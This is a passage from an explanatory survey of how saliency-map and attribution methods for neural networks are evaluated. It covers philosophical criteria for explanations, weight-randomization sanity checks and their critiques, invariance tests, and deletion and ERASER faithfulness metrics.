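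Buijsman argues that saliency maps are not explanations by this standard. They show which pixels are relevant, but not how those pixels lead to the output or what an alternative input or outcome would be. They can still reveal a fault, for example if a map for "tank" highlights the sky. They can also suggest a generalization. For example, maps for the tench, a fish, highlighted fingers because people were holding the fish in most of the training photographs.

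The gradients behind a saliency map supply a generalization if we want to explain the network's score for a class rather than its choice of class. They give a linear approximation of the network around the image, which also covers other images with other scores, though only ones very close to the original. The usual saliency map loses this generalization because it drops the gradients' signs and rescales their values.

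Rule extraction, which approximates a network with a set of explicit rules, does better on Buijsman's account. A decision tree nearly always qualifies as an explanation, because its other branches cover cases with other outcomes. A rule that assigns a class when at least M of N features are present may need the rules for the other classes alongside it. LORE, another method, gives one rule for the decision and separate conditions for changing it. For a refused loan, it might give the rule that a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car is refused, and add that an income above 900 would lead to approval. Neither statement covers incomes between 800 and 900, so Buijsman considers the result not quite an explanation.

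### What makes one explanation deeper than another

Many generalizations meet this minimum, but some explain more than others. Buijsman calls an explanation deeper if it lets us correctly answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Using more abstract variables can make an explanation deeper. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. Similarly, "the picture is mostly yellow" explains the banana label better than "these particular pixels are yellow".

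A variable can also be too abstract. For example, an explanation could be that the pigeon pecked because of "something stimulating", defined as a red card, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain. This is true and covers more cases, but most of the list is irrelevant to the card. Buijsman therefore prefers the most abstract variable that doesn't bring in unrelated alternatives.

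An explanation's scope can extend beyond a single network. If a network links fingers to tench because they appeared together in its training data, the same kind of explanation applies to a hiring system that learned to reject women because its own records were skewed. Accuracy matters too. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is less accurate than "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" if only the low-density kind does harm.

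These qualities can conflict. A table listing the network's output for every possible image would be perfectly accurate, but it would use raw pixels as its variables and apply to only one network. Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, slightly more accurate one, but gives no formula for weighing size against accuracy.

A saliency map is shallow in these terms because its variables are pixels and it covers only one photograph. The claim that the network relies on the red breast to recognize robins is deeper, so it needs evidence from many photographs. But both describe how outputs depend on inputs, not how the network computes the outputs from the inputs.

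### Causal and falsifiable accounts of the mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for explanations of the mechanism. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. "The network knows what robins look like" fails most of these conditions. "This channel responds to red breasts and raises the robin score through these weights" could meet them if the rest of the chain were filled in.

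An explanation can be faithful to a network in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations. One attempt to measure this internal agreement is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps whose result a simple causal model predicts correctly.

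The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for judging claims about what activations represent. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test for misrepresentation, one could take the candidate activations from a photograph of a red-breasted robin and insert them while the network processes a photograph of a grey-breasted bird. If the activations represent "red breast", the network should treat the grey bird as if it had a red breast.

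Descriptions of internal states often combine claims that need different evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes an activation in a sentence, then checks how well a second component can reconstruct the activation from that sentence alone. The sentence might include both the claim that the activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the claim that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough for the reconstruction, an accurate reconstruction doesn't support the second claim, which has to be tested by intervening on the activation.

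Two explanations can also look valid and contradict each other. This has happened with two published accounts of how a network performs the same algorithmic task, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper on how to choose between explanations. One of the qualities it recommends is being hard to vary, which it defines with the function

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E).

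Here P(data | E) is the probability of the observations if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases hv. For example, a channel labelled "red breast" might also respond to fire engines. Changing the label to "red breast or fire engine" fits the data better but makes the label more complex, and the next exception will need another addition. "Large red patch" might fit equally well and be simpler. Different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently, so the formula doesn't settle every dispute.

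An explanation that meets all these conditions still describes only the network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) warns scientists against inferring that a phenomenon works the way a successful model of it does. A network might predict a disease perfectly from a feature that has no part in causing it, and a faithful explanation would report that the network relies on that feature. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, but confirming it takes evidence from outside the network.

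### Consistency as a substitute for a known answer

Axioms are one way to judge methods when no correct answers are available. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose another, which is to check consistency. They begin with each method separately, which should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If z is an input together with its output, and X(z) is the explanation, the requirement for similar cases is

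d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ,

where d′ and d measure distances between cases and between explanations, and the context sets the tolerances ε and δ. Once several methods have passed, they should also agree with one another about the same case. They should not agree when the cases differ, since methods that always agree may share a fault.

Saliency maps have failed these tests. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of map but not the network's prediction. Other maps stay nearly the same when they should differ. Rudin shows nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and some maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones.

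A failure is not always the method's fault, however. If the gradient fluctuates between nearly identical images, as Smilkov and colleagues found, a faithful map of sensitivity has to fluctuate too. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret because both can be right, as when gradients and gradient times input ranked the two investments in opposite orders. Schuster and Boge restrict the comparison to methods with the same goal, but one of their example goals, "explaining an individual decision", is too broad to separate these two.

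They accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong, so they treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They leave it to experiments on networks for which the right explanation is known to measure how often consistent explanations are also correct.

### Different explanations for different users

Some philosophers doubt that one set of criteria could suit everyone. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four things that people want when they ask for an explanation:

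- what inside the model contributed to a particular output;
- how the model behaves in general;
- an account that a particular person can understand;
- a justification for using the model in its social role.

Developers looking for a bug mostly want to know what produced an output, while regulators may also need to know what justifies it. Yao considers saliency maps suited to the first purpose and would call them "diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority. They are comparable to a flight recorder, which records an aircraft's state before a crash. Investigators need its data, but their report also covers the crew, the maintenance and the rules.

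In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) extend pluralism to the mechanism itself. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the true one, and Williams and colleagues expect the same of neural networks. They would judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches a single "real" structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something definite to match, the network's own internal computation. But they agree that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, so the two views differ less in practice than they first appear to.

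The user's needs can affect which claims an explanation should make, but not whether those claims are true. A doctor and an engineer may need different explanations of a cancer classifier, but if both explanations include the claim that the classifier relies on surgical staples, the same experiment would test that claim.

In the robin example, a map's plausibility supports none of the four claims. Inconsistency is a reason to doubt a map, but consistency alone doesn't establish any of the claims. The other criteria relate to the claims as follows.

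| Claim | Criterion | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Faithfulness to the network's outputs near one input, within a stated tolerance | The scores predict how much the robin score changes when a few pixels change slightly |
| Reliance | A generalization that holds under changed conditions, and is deeper if it is broader and more accurate | Across many new photographs, recolouring the breast lowers the robin score about as much as predicted, and recolouring the background does not |
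| Content | Information, use and possible misrepresentation | A probe can read "red breast" from the component, silencing the component lowers the score for red-breasted birds, and inserting its activation makes the network treat a grey-breasted bird as red-breasted |
| Structure | Explanatory faithfulness, in a causal account that could prove false | The account correctly predicts the intermediate activations and the score when researchers change components separately and together |

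## Checking whether the map depends on the trained network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network, so its output can't support any of the four claims about one. Yet given the photograph of the robin on the lawn, it would draw a clear outline of the bird, and many people would accept that drawing as an explanation of the robin score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge-detector drawings with maps from several popular saliency methods, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the drawings.

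One way to catch this problem is to change the network drastically and see whether the map changes too. The reverse check is to make a change that doesn't affect the network's outputs and see whether the map stays the same.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues started from the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a method gives much the same map after researchers replace the weights with random numbers, the map can't help anyone debug the trained network.

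For photographs, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. The right category was among its top five predictions 93.9 per cent of the time. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2 per cent accuracy and the fully connected one reached 98.7 per cent.

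"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization resets the output layer, then the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remain, computing a new map after each reset. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. Independent randomization resets a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else.

To compare each new map with the original, they used three kinds of measure:

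- *Spearman rank correlation* is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
- *The structural similarity index (SSIM)* compares the average, the spread and the pattern of the scores, one small patch at a time.
- *The correlation between histograms of gradients* compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

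As a calibration, they compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all the measures came out very close to 0.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and neither did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's. The researchers also tested a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with random weights.

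Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation with signs included fell to 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so whether these two methods pass depends on whether the signs count. According to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Sundararajan and Taly argued in a reply that the signs should count, since integrated gradients passes when they are kept. However, people often look at maps without signs, and for them the outline is what matters.

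The choice of measure affects the results even for methods that passed. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that passed fully, and notes that for some others the maps looked very similar even though a measure showed a change.

The outline remains visible in gradient times input because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture, so bright pixels tend to get large scores, positive or negative, whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the picture dominated the result, especially for digits on an empty background. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also attributed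 the similarity of such maps to the multiplication by the input, and added that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

### Training on shuffled labels

Random weights make a network useless, so Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks that had learned something other than the real task. They shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that one 7 might be labelled 2 and another 5, and trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

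An explanation of how a network relates pictures to labels should differ between a network trained on random labels and one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare training on random labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it did not explain the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the digit remained easy to see. An analyst could easily mistake one of these maps for a sensible explanation from a network that recognises digits.

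### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

A convolutional network can produce a map with edges before any training, as Adebayo and colleagues showed for a network that slides one filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version of it is easy to work out by hand. Let the filter compute

uᵢ = ReLU(2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)

at each position i in a row of pixels, and let the output be the sum of all the uᵢ. Pixel i appears in uᵢ with weight 2 and in uᵢ₋₁ with weight −1, so its gradient is 2 if only uᵢ is active, −1 if only uᵢ₋₁ is active, and 1 if both are. Suppose that the row consists of dark pixels with value 1 followed by bright pixels with value 5. Every unit is active except the one at the last dark pixel, where 2 − 5 is negative. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is therefore 1 everywhere except at the boundary, where it is −1 on the dark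 side and 2 on the bright side. This map marks the edge although nobody chose the filter to detect edges.

Guided Backpropagation goes further and recovers the picture itself. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, whose weights all come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Take one patch y of the picture. A filter w responds to the patch only if w·y is positive. The backward pass returns to the patch the sum

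Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, over the filters that responded,

where vᵢ is the weight from filter i to the class score.

The filters that respond have little in common except that they all point partly in the direction of y. Their components in other directions are positive as often as negative, so they cancel when there are many filters. If filters that did not respond count as 0, the average filter is

(c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖,

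which is a copy of the patch with its contrast adjusted. In the true gradient, the weights vᵢ are also as often negative as positive, so these copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative vᵢ to 0. All the copies that remain have positive weights, so they add up, and together the patches reassemble the picture. The same thing happens for every class.

The recovery works only with enough filters for the cancellation, and larger filters require more of them. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, around a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each "filter" covers the whole picture, and Nie and colleagues could not get a comparable image even with 70,000 hidden units. They got a better image from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

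Training changes what Guided Backpropagation recovers. The first-layer filters of a trained network respond mostly to edges, and later layers are more selective, so image patches that activate none of them disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues tested this on the 16-layer network VGG-16 by loading trained weights up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Adding trained weights to the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

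The Guided Backpropagation map therefore depends somewhat on the trained network, but barely on the class it is supposed to explain. Across 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes and found much smaller differences for Guided Backpropagation than for plain gradients. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. For the robin, a sharp Guided Backpropagation map may indicate which parts of the picture get through the convolutional layers, but it is not evidence that the red breast favours "robin" over "sparrow".

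### Could the choice of task explain the failures?

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A random network's activations are strongest where the digit is, so faithful maps of the random and trained networks might both highlight it. The two maps would then agree even if the method depended on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this undermines the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation.

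They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which pictures the researcher uses for the comparison. To isolate the effect of the network on the map, one has to compare the trained and random networks task by task and average the results:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; M) is the map for picture x and network M, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that a picture like x comes from task t. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not emphasize.

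In one task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. On complete digits, its Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. In another task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. Maps for a network trained to name the digit highlighted the digit, and maps for a network trained to identify the shape highlighted the shape.

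The third experiment used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label always came from a group of five categories that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. After the network reached about 77 per cent accuracy in training, its map for "espresso" highlighted only the espresso, whereas the map for a random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally well in these examples.

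These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. They don't contradict the findings on class, because "baboon" was never a correct answer in the third experiment. Convolutional layers that had learned to ignore baboons would have produced the same map for every class. Guided Backpropagation also barely changed on the kind of task posed by ordinary photographs of single birds. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the network it explains, but they doubt that the check can separate good methods from bad ones if both pass it.

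### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the weight-randomization check, yet were better than plain gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowered the class score. They attribute this contradiction to two faults in the randomization check.

One lies in the measure of similarity. For each pair of patches A and B, the SSIM formula includes the factor

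(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If the covariance is 0, it is almost 0. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the advantage of plain gradients in this check may come from their noisiness.

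The other fault is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. We can write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers that still have their trained weights and g is the random layers above them. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map has to leave the lake dark before and after the randomization.

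Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Suppose two equal-sized groups of units feed into another unit through random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. A bright, busy region that strongly excites the lower layers will therefore usually matter to the random network as well.

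Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the top of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers unchanged. The network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. This counts in favour of the map, because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should be a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map at all. A method whose map changes a lot isn't necessarily better than one whose map changes a little. The second fault they find in the check applies mainly to networks that are only partly random, so a map that stays the same when every layer is random still counts against the method.

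### Repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these faults. One of their two versions of the test randomizes the network from the bottom up and compares maps averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input. Averaging reduces the noise that had lowered the similarity between maps, so gradients and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while Guided Backpropagation was almost unaffected. The largest gap between methods on SSIM narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

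Their other version does without a measure of similarity. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The result is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the map from the trained network and ê is the map after all the weights have become random. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, the method scores 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered.

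This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues had found. The image recovery that Nie and colleagues described may explain the reversal. Guided Backpropagation leaves out much of the background in a trained network but reproduces every detail of the image in a random one. The map therefore becomes more complex when the network is randomized, which gives the method a good score even though the random network's map is a copy of the image.

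Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three versions of the test are. A reliable test should give stable results after trivial changes to the input or the weights, and different results after drastic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. The new versions usually scored higher than the original, but sometimes only slightly. No saliency method ranked best on all the networks and datasets, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP. But the maps from every real method changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

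### Uses of the test since 2025

Researchers still run the randomization check on new methods, with varying strictness. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced SEAMS, a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. The paper's check used 100 ImageNet photographs and randomized every weight, which avoids the problem of partly trained networks. The average correlation between the maps before and after randomization was 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4 per cent. The maps clearly depend on the weights, though the remaining correlation suggests that part of each map comes from the photograph or the network's architecture.

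*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomized a network from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. The structure in its maps disappeared as soon as the first layer was randomized, whether the process started at the top or the bottom. This agreement is useful because Binder and colleagues' objection applies to only one of the two orders.

A new method can also fail this check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers of VGG-16 were reset to random weights. Some similarity is expected when only the top layers are random, but a correlation this high means the maps reflect almost nothing specific to what those layers learned.

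*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reset ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in the map as 1 minus the absolute correlation. With this measure, a map whose signs have all reversed counts as unchanged. The paper also shuffled the input's pixels and checked that the map changed. An edge detector would pass this second test too, because shuffling the pixels destroys the edges.

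### Adding the same amount to every class score

A classifier usually converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_c is the score for class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Now add the same quantity g(x), which may be any function of the input, to every class score. The numerator and every term in the denominator are multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so all the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each class score becomes

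∂z_c/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ.

For example, suppose a network's robin score is x₁ and its sparrow score is x₂. The gradient of the robin score with respect to the features x₁, x₂ and x₃ is (1, 0, 0). A second network adds 5x₃ to both scores. Both networks give the same probabilities for every input, but the second network's robin gradient is (1, 0, 5), so x₃ looks like the most important feature. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that the training loss also stays the same. Training therefore doesn't directly favour either network, and the paper raises the question of why the gradients of real networks have any meaningful structure.

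The gradient of the probability avoids the problem. It is

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ × ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ).

The added gradient ∂g/∂xᵢ appears once in each term inside the brackets because the probabilities sum to 1, so it cancels. When the two birds are equally likely, both networks give (0.25, −0.25, 0). The −0.25 is the evidence against "robin" from x₂, which the gradient of the robin score leaves out. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) works through this comparison. The disadvantage of using probabilities is saturation, meaning that the whole map fades when p_c is close to 1 because the expression in brackets is then close to 0. The gradient of the difference between two class scores, such as robin minus sparrow, is also unaffected by g and need not fade.

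*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used the same fact to change a Grad-CAM heatmap radically without changing any probability. If we add K times the sum of one channel's activations to every class score, that channel's average gradient rises by K for every class, and so does its weight in the map. With a large K, the map shows little except that channel. Someone could in principle use this to make a cancer classifier's heatmaps highlight tissue while the classifier still relied on surgical staples.

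The altered maps are correct for the class score, which does depend on the added quantity. They are misleading only if the reader takes them to explain the probability or the choice of class. Anyone who presents a gradient map should therefore say which output it describes.

### Shifting the input

Shifting every input by a constant and adjusting the network to compensate also leaves the outputs unchanged. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found that this simple preprocessing step changed the maps produced by many methods. They proposed a requirement called input invariance, under which a method should be no more sensitive to a transformation of the input than the network is.

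Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. Let a second network receive x′ = x + m, where m is constant, and change the unit's bias to b − w·m. The unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

so it has the same activation as before. If we do this for every unit in the first layer, all the later activations are the same too, and so are the outputs and the gradients.

Gradient times input changes when the pixel values are shifted, because it multiplies the same gradient by a different number. For example, suppose a network computes f = 2x₁ + x₂, with brightness coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a black first pixel and a white second one, the input is (0, 1), the output is 1 and the scores are 0 and 1. If the same pixels are coded from −1 to 0, the input becomes (−1, 0), and the network adjusted for this coding is 2x′₁ + x′₂ + 3. Its output is still 1, but the scores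 are −2 and 0, so the second pixel, which had the higher score, now has a score of 0.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros gives the same two answers here, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. If the baseline is black in both codings, (0, 0) in the first and (−1, −1) in the second, the scores are 0 and 1 both times. Integrated gradients therefore fails here because zero is treated as neutral regardless of what it represents. Gradient times input has no separate baseline, so it can't be corrected this way.

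Guided Backpropagation passes the input-shift test because its backward pass uses only the weights, the activations and the signals from higher layers, none of which the shift changes. An edge detector also passes if the shift is the same for every pixel, because it responds to differences in brightness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both weight randomization and the input-shift test among its metrics, and these two examples show why a method needs to pass more than one test.

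### Small changes to the input that rearrange the map

A map can also change when the network stays the same and the input changes almost imperceptibly. The change can be unintended, as in Smilkov and colleagues' experiment with invisible noise, or deliberate. Adebayo and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, in which Ghorbani and colleagues used attacks to manipulate the maps of several methods.

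The function max(x₁, x₂) shows how such an attack can succeed. At (1, 1.001) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (0, 1). At (1.001, 1) the output is still 1.001, but the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each input by 0.001 moves the entire saliency score from one feature to the other. A deep network has many ReLU units and many max-pooling units, which take the maximum over a small region. An attacker can look for a change to the picture that pushes many of these units past such a switching point while the class score stays about the same.

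Smoothing the function reduces the effect. We can replace max(x₁, x₂) with

(1/β) × log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)),

which approaches the maximum as β grows. With β = 100, the gradient is about (0.48, 0.52) at the first point and (0.52, 0.48) at the second, so the map hardly changes, and the output is 1.007 instead of 1.001. With β = 10,000 the output is almost exact, but the gradient again jumps from one feature to the other. More smoothing gives more stable maps, but of a function that differs more from the original.

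Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied this idea to whole networks, replacing max-pooling with a function of this kind and the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. The explanations became more reliable on a measure that compares attribution scores with the actual effects of changing the input. SmoothGrad gets a similar result without altering the network. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, it gives each feature about 0.5 at both points.

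A stable map isn't always more faithful than an unstable one. An attack that moves the bright region away from the breast is good evidence against using the map to claim that the robin score depends on the breast in photographs like this one. But if the claim covers only this exact photograph and tiny changes to it, the map may be correct both before and after the attack.

### What it takes to pass

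The table compares how several methods respond to the changes described above. "Class scores shifted" means that the network adds the same function of the input to every class score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A method passes if its map changes when the weights are random and stays the same in the other two cases.

| Method | All weights random | Class scores shifted | Input shifted |
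|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the class score | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Gradient of the probability | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Gradient times input, on the class score | Signs change, outline remains | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients on the class score, baseline always 0 | Signs change, outline remains | Changes | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes on ordinary photographs | Can change | Stays the same |
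| Edge detector | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A method can pass the test in every column even if its maps contain no information about which pixels influenced the robin score. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's probabilities for a photograph and fills the map with the generator's output. Randomizing the weights would change the probabilities and therefore the whole map. Shifting the class scores or the input would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the map would stay the same.

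Sarpong and Commey treat the two randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. A map of the robin that stays the same when the weights are random is poor evidence for any of the four claims. Even if the map changes, its bright region may be in the wrong place, and finding that out requires changing the highlighted pixels.

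## Checking whether the highlighted features matter

If the red breast helped produce the robin score, hiding the breast should lower the score. Researchers can test a map this way by changing its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how the output changes. They need such a check because different methods often produce conflicting maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

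### Hiding and restoring features

A deletion test hides a picture's pixels in steps, starting with those the saliency map scores highest, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. An insertion test starts with a blank picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers plot the confidence at each step and summarise the curve by the area under it. If the map ranks the pixels well, confidence drops early during deletion, so the area is small, and recovers early during insertion, so the area is large.

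Suppose a network is 90 per cent confident that a picture shows a robin. We hide the pixels in four equal steps, starting with those that a saliency map ranks highest. With one map, the confidence falls to 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels hidden is 0.25. With another map, it falls to 80, 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the area is 0.55. The first map has the smaller area, so it did better at finding pixels that the network depends on in this picture.

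The same result on many photographs would support the claim that the network relies on the breast region, but it would not show whether the network uses the breast's colour, shape or texture, because hiding the region removes all three. The deletion test also ignores the sizes of the scores and uses only their order. A map can fail the test and still show sensitivity correctly, as a plain gradient map can under saturation.

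For text, researchers often use two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives the review "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.3 without "wonderful" and rises to 0.95 with "wonderful" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so highlighting that word is a good explanation by both measures.

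*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) applied both measures to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had the highest comprehensiveness when the researchers explained the top prediction's score, and integrated gradients had the highest when they explained the loss, but most of the differences were small. Combining the scores for a word's embedding into one number by taking their Euclidean length usually gave higher comprehensiveness than taking their mean, in which positive and negative scores cancel, but neither was consistently better on sufficiency.

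### The trouble with blank pixels

Covering part of a photograph with a grey patch produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden pixels mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

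One alternative is to fill the gap with something that plausibly belongs there. If S is the set of visible features, the score then becomes the average

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

over real inputs X that match the picture on those features. Sarpong and Commey note that this keeps the inputs realistic but is hard to estimate. It also measures something different. If we hide the breast of a bird that is otherwise clearly a robin, the most plausible filling is another red breast. The score would then hardly change, even if the network relied on nothing else.

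### Remove and retrain

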